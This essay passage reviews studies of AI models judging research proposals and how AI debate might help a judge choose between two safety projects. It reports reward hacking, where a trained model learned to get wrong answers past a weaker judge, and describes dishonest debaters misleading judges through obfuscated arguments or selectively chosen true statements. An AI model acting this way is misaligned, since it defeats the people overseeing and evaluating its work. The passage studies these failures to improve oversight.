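The figure for editors comes from 48 people who each rated only eight of the 120 pitches, so a typical pitch got about three votes. Gong and colleagues dropped the 31 pitches with tied votes and counted the other 89. A single editor was right 36.2 percent of the time on average. More votes probably wouldn't have helped much, because each pitch got about 21 votes from the junior researchers and their majority did no better. The editors' confidence, seniority and familiarity with the topic didn't predict who was right.

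The frontier models were the best general-purpose systems of March 2026. Their instructions were to judge novelty and usefulness, and included a description of each tier. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of pitches in a single tier. GPT-5.5, which Gong and colleagues tested two months later, did no better.

The models trained to reason wrote a chain of thought before naming a tier. They received a full reward for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring one and nothing for any other. They also received nothing if the tier they named didn't match the one their reasoning supported.

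Fine-tuning worked in the other seven fields too. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology, and the 24 main models gained 35 percentage points on average over their untuned versions. Fine-tuning all 24 required about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

Gong and colleagues conclude that "tacit standards do not survive the channel of explicit instruction". Large models given the criteria in words did little better than chance, while much smaller models fine-tuned on thousands of verdicts without reasons beat the editors. Training that rewarded written reasoning gave worse results than training on the verdicts alone. Gong and colleagues compare this with the experiments in which giving reasons harmed people's judgment, and they think the fine-tuned models recovered what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge,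 which no individual editor could have explained.

### Ranking pitches and grading them

Naming the exact tier is an odd test of taste because it requires both ranking the pitches and knowing where each tier begins. An editor who put all 120 pitches in perfect order but was one tier too generous would label the strong pitches exceptional, the fair ones strong and the limited ones fair. Only the truly exceptional pitches would get the right label, so she would score 25 percent, the same as someone guessing.

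Real editors seem to have had a mild form of this problem. Their agreement on exact tiers was close to zero (0.047, where 1 is perfect), but it rose to 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. They also had a different task from the fine-tuned models. In the survey, they judged how good each idea was without seeing examples of how the study had graded the journals, while the models were trained on thousands of those examples.

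Gong and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on where anyone draws the lines, in which a model saw two pitches and picked the better one:

| Model | Correct choices between two pitches |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2, untuned | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untuned | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1, untuned | 76.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, untuned | 74.0% |

Guessing would get 50 percent here. The fine-tuned model got 84 percent, and the same model got 76 percent before fine-tuning. About three quarters of its advantage over guessing at ranking pitches was therefore there before it saw any verdicts. The examples improved the ranking by 8 points on 300 pairs, which is unlikely to be luck, but they seem to have helped much more with how strictly to grade.

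That weakens the conclusion about instructions considerably. Strictness is hard to convey in words, but it isn't the most fundamental part of research taste, and someone who only has to choose between two projects doesn't need it. The editors didn't take the test with pairs, so nobody knows whether they would have beaten the untuned models.

The result for written reasoning is weaker still, because Gong and colleagues tried only one set-up, in one field. The reward they used may also have encouraged the model to name a middle tier when unsure, though the final test gives no credit for near misses. If the four tiers are equally common, always answering "strong" earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40 on average, while always answering "exceptional" earns 0.325. GPT-5.5 also did no better with reasoning. Across all eight fields, it got 31.2 percent right when it reasoned at length and 32.3 percent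 when it answered at once. But both scores are so close to chance that they are little evidence of how reasoning would affect a model with some skill at grading.

### What a journal's name measures

Even a perfect score on this test would not demonstrate perfect taste. Gong and colleagues note that a good idea can end up in a minor journal because the authors carried it out badly, and that an ordinary one can reach a top journal through excellent methods and writing. The choice of referees also matters. These factors limit how accurate any judge of ideas could be on this test.

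A bigger worry is that a model could do well by recognising topics instead of judging ideas. In psychology, where accuracy was highest, the "fair" tier includes journals on ageing, happiness and the psychology of women, and the "limited" tier includes journals on ecopsychology and on religion and spirituality. A model that answers "fair" whenever a pitch mentions happiness will often be right, however good the idea is. In economics, the best model was right 97 percent of the time when it answered "fair", a tier that includes journals on health economics, economic history and population economics. It was right only 64 percent of the time when it answered "exceptional", which covers general-interest journals.

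Gong and colleagues reply that if such surface cues were enough, the untuned models would have used them. But an untuned model has no information about how the study graded each journal. In a side experiment, they gave frontier models lists of journals as a guide to the tiers. The models then began matching pitches to journals by topic and style, so Gong and colleagues left this version out of their main comparison. A fine-tuned model could be matching in the same way without this showing in its output. However, the lists did not bring the frontier models up to the level of the fine-tuned ones.

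Most of what the models learned was also specific to one field. The four models trained on management averaged only 32 to 38 percent in the other seven fields. This is what one would expect if the models relied on topics, but it doesn't prove that they did, because different fields may well have different standards. A better test would compare pitches on the same topic from journals in different tiers.

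The pitches also aren't quite proposals, because an AI model extracted them from finished papers, and some reveal how the work turned out. The stated key contribution of one is to reveal the "dark side" of working hard for one's family, which sounds as if it was written after seeing the data. Every pitch also comes from a completed and published project, so a model can't learn from projects that failed or couldn't get funding.

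Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object to any use of journal decisions or citations, arguing that both reflect visibility and prestige more than quality. They asked eight models to choose between the next step that a paper's authors recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. The models picked the authors' step, regardless of which option came first, in 45.0 to 67.5 percent of 80 pairs. Simply choosing the option whose wording was closer to the project description would have picked the authors' step in 80 percent of the pairs, more often than any of the models did. High agreement with researchers can therefore come from matching wording, which requires no research taste.

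### A model that learned from citations and gave reasons

Training with written reasoning has worked in at least one other study. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period. The models saw the titles and abstracts and had to say which paper had more citations. They reasoned in writing before they answered and earned a reward only for the right answer. A medium-sized model improved from 69.7 to 82.7 percent on a test that counted an answer only if the model picked the same paper in either order. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent without this training. The trained model also improved on papers from the following year, and at predicting which of two papers got better scores from a conference's reviewers. So a model trained to reason can sometimes learn a community's preferences.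 But the main results include no version trained to answer without reasoning, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing.

Tong and colleagues controlled for topic more carefully than the journal study did. When they matched papers by topic, or by author and date, training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the model had evidently learned more than which subjects are popular. Its written reasons are less reassuring. In the example they print, it compares two machine-learning papers by their publication dates, their "citation momentum" and how quickly their subfields change. These are sensible reasons to expect a paper to attract citations, but only some of them are reasons to think the work was worth doing.

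### Models choosing their own projects

These models all judged other people's work, but the models in *IdeaTaste* wrote their own proposals, which rarely matched what researchers went on to do. Zhong and colleagues told the models more about the field, such as which topics and methods were common and how crowded each was. This changed how widely the proposals spread but hardly brought them closer to what researchers did. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap either. These results fit the view that descriptions of a field don't pass on its taste, although Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether examples would do better by fine-tuning models on the field's past choices. Expert reviewers found that the AI proposals fell furthest behind human papers in how likely they were to succeed and least behind in presentation, so a judge who relies on how well a proposal reads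 would miss most of the difference.

Copying a community's decisions doesn't show whether its rejected ideas were good. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem by having six leading models propose and rank small experiments, then having a separate AI agent attempt all of them, including those ranked last. The 415 experiments were based on seven recent papers, and AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that they did better than taking whichever experiment the model had written down first. As far as Kanke could measure, the models' forecasts of the results were also no more accurate than those of a fresh copy that had read only the paper and the five proposals. These models can produce worthwhile experiments, but their rankings added little. AI auditors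 decided which experiments were valuable, so only part of the judgment was checked against results.

### What an unexplained score is worth

Someone judging between two projects could treat a fine-tuned model like a colleague who has a good record but never explains his judgments. The doctor who trusted Darlene's sense that a baby was in trouble was in a similar position, though Darlene could also give him a list of signs. The value of such a record depends on the outcomes used to score it. Goldberg could compare his formulas with independent diagnoses, whereas the journal study compares a model's predictions with the same kind of journal decision it was trained to imitate.

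A made-up figure shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that when two pitches come from journals in different tiers, the higher tier has the project that was really more worth doing 65 percent of the time. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the journals' mistakes, a model that picks the higher tier 84.3 percent of the time picks the better project with probability

0.843 × 0.65 + 0.157 × 0.35 ≈ 0.60.

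The corresponding figure for the untuned version, at 76 percent, is 0.58. An 8-point lead in predicting journals shrinks to between 2 and 3 points in choosing projects.

Without waiting for any outcomes, the judge should check how the model did on work from the same field that appeared after its training, and whether it still did well when both projects were on the same topic. She can also check the model's confidence. Averaged over the eight fields, the fine-tuned models were right about 95 percent of the time on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. Confidence is therefore useful, but it will also be high when a model has only recognised a topic the journal often publishes.

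Researchers can also experiment on the model, which is hard to do with an editor. They could rewrite a pitch about happiness as one about memory, keep the design the same, and see whether the tier changes. Then they could keep the topic and make the question less original. Grading a hundred pitches with the smallest model costs about a tenth of a cent, so they could try thousands of variations. The results might give a judge a reason to weigh instead of an unexplained score, or they might show that the model was mostly responding to the word "happiness".

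Such a score reflects what was in fashion when its training data was produced, which matters most when the field's standards have changed or are about to. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management papers from 2015 to 2020. It got 46.7 percent of the recent pitches right, compared with 58.3 percent for the same model trained on newer papers, and it called about 50 percent too many of them exceptional because the top journals had become harder to get into. Newer data can fix that problem but not a mistake the whole field shares. A model trained on what artificial intelligence journals accepted in the 1970s would have learned to mark down neural networks, and it would have looked accurate for years. A low score for an unusual project may therefore mean only that the field doesn't do that kind of work.

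A debater could reasonably cite a model's score if she also gives the model's record, for example that it picked the paper from the better journal in 253 of 300 pairs in this field. Without that record, hearing that the model scored her project higher gives a judge almost nothing to weigh. The record also gives the opponent something to challenge. He might show that the score drops when the topic changes, or that the training data contained nothing like this project. The judge should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the debater argues that a project is novel and the model is responding to the same claim of novelty in the pitch, the score adds very little.

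A score is much less useful if a debater has practised raising it. Tong and colleagues trained a second model to propose research ideas by rewarding the ideas that one of their citation judges preferred. Nobody has carried out any of the ideas, but three other AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5 percent of the time. When the reward came from a judge that had never learned from citations, they preferred the trained model's ideas 73 percent of the time.

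## An AI debate over two research proposals

When a debater quotes a trained model's score, the judge has to take it largely on trust. Irving and colleagues designed debate to require less trust. The debaters split a large claim into smaller ones, then split whichever piece they disagree about, until the judge can settle what remains. When the debate is over two research proposals, this procedure settles many of the disagreements but tends not to settle those that depend on taste.

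### Splitting a claim until the judge can check it

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. Suppose an AI debater, Alice, claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge has time to test one number but not a hundred, so Alice has to say how many primes each half of the range contains. She answers 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the upper half contains only 10. He challenges her count of 11, and Alice has to split the upper half in the same way. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about a single number, such as 91. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so it is not prime and Alice loses.

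Alice can't hide a wrong total by splitting it, because at least one of the halves must be wrong too. If she had said 25 and split it honestly, Bob would have had no winning challenge. The method also works for much bigger questions, since a range of a billion numbers takes only about 30 splits. In theory, perfect debaters could lead a judge who can do only quick checks to the right answer on any question in PSPACE, a huge class of computational problems.

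Real debaters aren't perfect, so the method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. Lying is very hard in a debate about how many primes are in a range, because the counts for the two halves must add up to the total and every number is either prime or not.

### Two safety projects

A hypothetical funder can pay for one of two four-month projects. The first would test whether a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought misses more cheating after the model is trained to write a shorter one, which developers can do to save money. The second would record the internal activity of small models throughout their training and look for a change that comes before a model first cheats.

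Alice argues for the short-reasoning project and Bob for the early-sign project. Alice splits her claim like this:

- The short-reasoning project is the better choice.
  - It is new.
    - Nobody has published this experiment. (*fact to look up*)
  - The team can finish it in four months.
    - A suitable model and a set of coding tasks with known ways to cheat already exist. (*fact to look up*)
    - The training will cost less than $50,000. (*forecast*)
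  - It will probably teach developers something.
    - It has a 70 percent chance of a clear result. (*forecast*)
  - The early-sign project is a long shot.
    - Two other teams looked for such a sign and found nothing. (*fact to look up*)
    - This team has a 10 percent chance of finding one. (*forecast*)
  - The prize isn't big enough to justify the long shot.
    - An early sign would be worth less than seven clear results about short reasoning. (*bare judgment of promise*)
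    - The changes in the team's first recordings look like noise. (*bare judgment of promise*)

The debate starts well. Bob cites a paper that seems to have already done the short-reasoning experiment, but the judge reads it and finds that it used arithmetic problems and never looked at cheating. Bob also points out that teams usually have to repeat a training run two or three times, so the judge triples Alice's cost estimate and still gets less than $50,000.

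The forecasts are harder to check. The judge can't do it for the 70 percent estimate before the project is over, but can at least ask how often similar projects gave clear results.

The figure of seven comes from comparing average gains. If a clear result about short reasoning is worth 1 and an early sign is worth V, Alice's project is better when 0.7 × 1 > 0.1 × V, or V < 7. Alice puts V at about 4 and Bob at 10. Bob argues that developers could stop a training run before the model learned to cheat. Alice replies that a sign found in small models may not appear in large ones. They can split their disagreement into the chance that the sign appears in large models and the chance that developers would act on it, but both are forecasts about the next several years. They would still have to decide how much a prevented disaster is worth compared with a cheaper monitor that works.

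The argument about noise stalls sooner. Bob says the recordings look like the beginning of something because the change is sudden, shows up in three of the five models, and comes at about the same point in training. The judge can check all three reasons in the recordings. Alice can accept them all and still think the change is noise, because there is no rule like addition for getting from these features to a verdict. The judge has to either go with whichever debater sounds surer or look at the recordings and guess.

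Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. Here the most honest answer may be that the choice depends on whether V is above or below seven, and that nobody knows which. A funder would find this useful, but she would still have to choose. If judges accept ignorance too easily, debaters will claim it every time.

### Why the debate gets stuck

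*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains much of this. It calls a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about it. One example is deciding which research directions deserve resources. The paper argues that people's judgment of such tasks is often systematically wrong. Splitting a fuzzy task can leave fuzzy subtasks. For instance, someone assessing whether a new AI system is safe may have to decide how much an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model matters. Splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. In this debate, it helped with the cost and the earlier paper, but the judge still had to decide the part that Alice and Bob mainly disagreed about.

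Even if the judge assesses every piece correctly, someone still has to combine them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest an AI system is safe but share one unproven assumption. If that assumption is false, all ten may fail. Bob's three models have the same problem if they were all trained on the same data, because a quirk of the data could have produced the change in each.

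Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, work out when debaters can safely combine many uncertain pieces. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers in an area are correct and support it. Alice says two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the real share is at most half, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she counts in her favour. If Bob picks one of the papers she counts at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one she is wrong about. With ten picks, his chance is at least about 94 percent.

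If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one mistake overturns the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's case is too sensitive to small errors. This rule is sensible for fuzzy evidence but hard to satisfy for research proposals. Alice's case fails if V is 8 instead of 4, and Bob's fails if it is 6 instead of 10. Either of them could be right and still have no argument that is less sensitive to such errors. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that can be questioned but not inspected. Their theory assumes that the judge answers the last small question correctly, which is doubtful when the question is one of taste.

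Long arguments cause a different problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a false conclusion in which neither side could find the mistake. They call these obfuscated arguments. Suppose an argument has 200 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart.

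A debater with a sound argument could answer the charge that it contains a mistake by convincing the judge that her opponent would have found one if it existed. Barnes and Christiano point out that she may know this but be unable to explain how she knows, for example because her belief rests on "an intuition based on seeing many examples". An experienced researcher defending a long, detailed plan could be in this position. She may be right that any serious mistake would have come to light by now, but her opponent can still insist that there is one somewhere.

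### Knowing something from thousands of examples

Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by reasoning step by step and knowledge gained by learning patterns in data. Debate is good at checking the first kind. They think experts are justified in being 90 percent confident of far more things than they could prove to a layperson with an argument of reasonable length. Similarly, an AI model that has read every paper in a field might know that a project will fail without being able to prove it to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an argument can be short in a form an AI can check but far too long to write out in a form a person can check.

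Paul Christiano had proposed a way round this in *Learning the prior* (2020). A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Neural networks have priors too, in the sense that their design and training make them pick up some patterns more readily than others, and these may be patterns that no sensible person would rely on. Christiano wanted to use people's priors instead. Applied to research proposals, his method would work roughly like this:

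1. Collect a large set of old proposals, x, with a record of how each project turned out, y. Nobody has time to read them all.
2. Have a computer search for a set of notes, z, that would help a person predict the outcomes. One note might be that projects which depend on another company's data usually run late.
3. Ask people how plausible the notes are in themselves, and how likely each outcome would be if the notes were true. Models trained to imitate these answers can supply most of them.
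4. Keep the notes with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over all the old projects.
5. Give people the notes and ask them to judge some of the new proposals. Then train a model to imitate those judgments on the rest.

The first term is higher for notes that make sense to people, and the second is higher for notes that fit the record. Suppose people find one note 100 times as plausible as another, but the less plausible one makes each of 200 outcomes 5 percent more likely. Since 1.05²⁰⁰ is about 17,000, the less plausible note scores far higher overall. The method could therefore find a cue that surprises experts, as a falling temperature might surprise someone who expects an infected baby to have a fever. With only 20 projects, the factor would be less than 3, and the more plausible note would score higher.

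If it worked, Bob could point to a note about early signs and the record behind it, without needing to argue from first principles. But *Notes on Learning the Prior* remarks that the details were never settled. In the comments under his post, Christiano says that the idea "seems really hard" and may only restate the problem. To be as useful as what a neural network has learned, the notes might have to look a lot like the network's own weights, which nobody can read. Research taste poses a further obstacle, because the records contain little about projects that nobody funded.

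### What experiments show about judges

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested debate as a way to train a model. They had a model solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. The model soon learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic who attacked each solution, its accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the true answers.

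In early trials, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting objections to 150 words, but they acknowledge that the limit also stops an honest critic from explaining anything complicated. A critic that needed to describe several past projects would run out of space.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges without further training. A stronger model answered a programming or logic problem, and a weaker one judged whether the answer was right. Adding a critic improved the judge's labels by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising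 wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same three researchers describe a success and a failure. One program had to build a tree, a branching structure of points, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. The critic noticed that the program accepted a total of 3 for 3 points, although n points need a total of at least 2n − 1, which is 5 in this case. The judge did the calculation and changed its verdict. In another case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong answer when n = 0, but the judge rejected the objection because it believed the code contained a special case that wasn't there. In that pairing, judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves 82 percent of the time without a critic but only 31 percent of the time with one.

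Removing the later rounds of argument hardly changed the verdicts. The benefit came from one good objection that the judge could check, such as "the total can't be less than 5," rather than one like "it looks like noise."

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that people gained more accuracy from debate than most weaker models did. The experiment deliberately included about as many people with false beliefs about a topic as with true ones. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate, whereas hearing only one side left it at about 50 percent. The gain is encouraging, but the percentages imply only about 90 judges, so the final score isn't clearly better than guessing. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be chance. People's confidence was informative,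 since those who were at least 75 percent sure after a debate were right 74 percent of the time.

An earlier, informal test came from the Deception Chess games on the forum LessWrong. A weak player took advice from stronger players, some of whom secretly wanted him to lose. His position was close to a judge's, but there were too few games to conclude much, and an adviser could always support a move by showing what would happen next.

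All of these tasks are very different from choosing research, because someone can check the answer by running the program, looking up the discovery or playing out the game. No published study seems to have tested whether debate helps a judge choose between research proposals. Elasky and colleagues name proposals as one of the harder cases they care about, and say that their results are not yet evidence about them. The closest test is probably the *TASTE* study, but the people in its discussions were also the judges, and nobody knew which proposals were better.

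Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research that is too recent to be in the models' training data. Two debaters could argue over a pair of such projects as if neither project had started, and the experimenters could compare the verdict with the results. This would be worth doing, though someone would still have to decide which result mattered more.

### What a debater can offer instead of a full argument

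Bob can't prove that the recordings show the beginning of something, but he can give the judge other evidence. He might start with past cases, such as three projects that found a sudden change inside a model before its behaviour changed. The judge can look these up, but they may be the only successes in forty attempts, and Bob has an incentive not to mention the failures. Alice should ask him for a rule that picks out all the relevant projects, then check some at random, as in Li and colleagues' example, though this would still miss failures that nobody published.

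Selecting true facts can also do harm that outlasts the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can win with accurate statements while choosing them to influence the judge's beliefs about something else. Each choice may reveal very little, but the effect adds up over many rounds. Bob might deserve to win this debate and still leave the funder with far too high an opinion of every project that looks inside models.

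Bob could teach the judge to see what he sees by showing pairs of old recordings, each with one that led to a real discovery and one that turned out to be noise. Four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves in a similar way, without any explanation. The judge can then try new pairs with the answers hidden. A guesser has only about a 5 percent chance of getting eight or more out of ten right, so a score that high would show that the judge had learned something, though it might be the wrong thing. If all of Bob's successes come from large models, the judge may just learn to prefer large models, and will still do well on the new pairs if Bob picks those too. Alice should therefore choose the test pairs, or they should be drawn at random.

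Questioning Bob as carefully as Klein's group questioned nurses might turn his impression into a cue. For example, real signs might appear at the same point in training in every model, while noise appears at different points. The judge can check whether the recordings fit this pattern and, if there are enough old ones, how often noise fits it too. A dishonest Bob could search the recordings for a striking feature and then claim it was his cue all along, so it is safer to make him name the cue before anyone records the next five models.

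Judging by track record is easier, because the judge only has to know how often Bob has been right about similar questions. But in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, the same model played both sides. If Alice and Bob were also the same model, they would have identical records, and the funder couldn't use those to tell which of them is right this time. She would learn more by asking the model for its opinion before giving it a side to defend. A developer could also show her only the luckiest of many versions of a model. If 100 versions each guess at random on 20 yes-or-no outcomes, the chance that at least one gets 15 or more right is about 88 percent. And a model's record of predicting next week's experiments is weak evidence that it can predict which research direction will matter in five years.

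The right scoring rule makes forecasts harder to fake. Suppose that Alice and Bob both think a claim is 98 percent likely, but Alice says 99.99 percent to sound surer. If the win goes to whoever gave the outcome the higher probability, Alice wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a score based on the logarithm of that probability. Alice then gains 0.02 on Bob each time the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, so exaggerating puts her about 0.09 behind him per forecast on average.

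The forecast has to be about something that will happen soon. Suppose Bob proposes a two-week pilot on five new models. He and Alice agree that it would succeed 80 percent of the time if there is an early sign for the full project to find, and 20 percent of the time if there isn't. They also still agree that the chance of finding one is 10 percent. If the pilot succeeds, that chance rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

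Bob's project is then better if V is more than about 2.3, so Alice, who thinks V is 4, should change her mind. If the pilot fails, the chance drops to about 2.7 percent and V would have to be more than about 26 for Bob's project to be better, so Bob should concede. Either way, they can agree on which project to choose even if they still disagree about how much an early sign is worth.

A persuasive debater could spoil this by proposing a pilot that would succeed even if the idea were wrong. Before paying for the pilot, the judge should ask both sides how likely that outcome is. Some good directions also have no quick test. A two-week attempt to train networks with several layers would probably have failed in 1970, because nobody had a good method yet, and a funder could easily have taken the failure as a reason to give up on neural networks.
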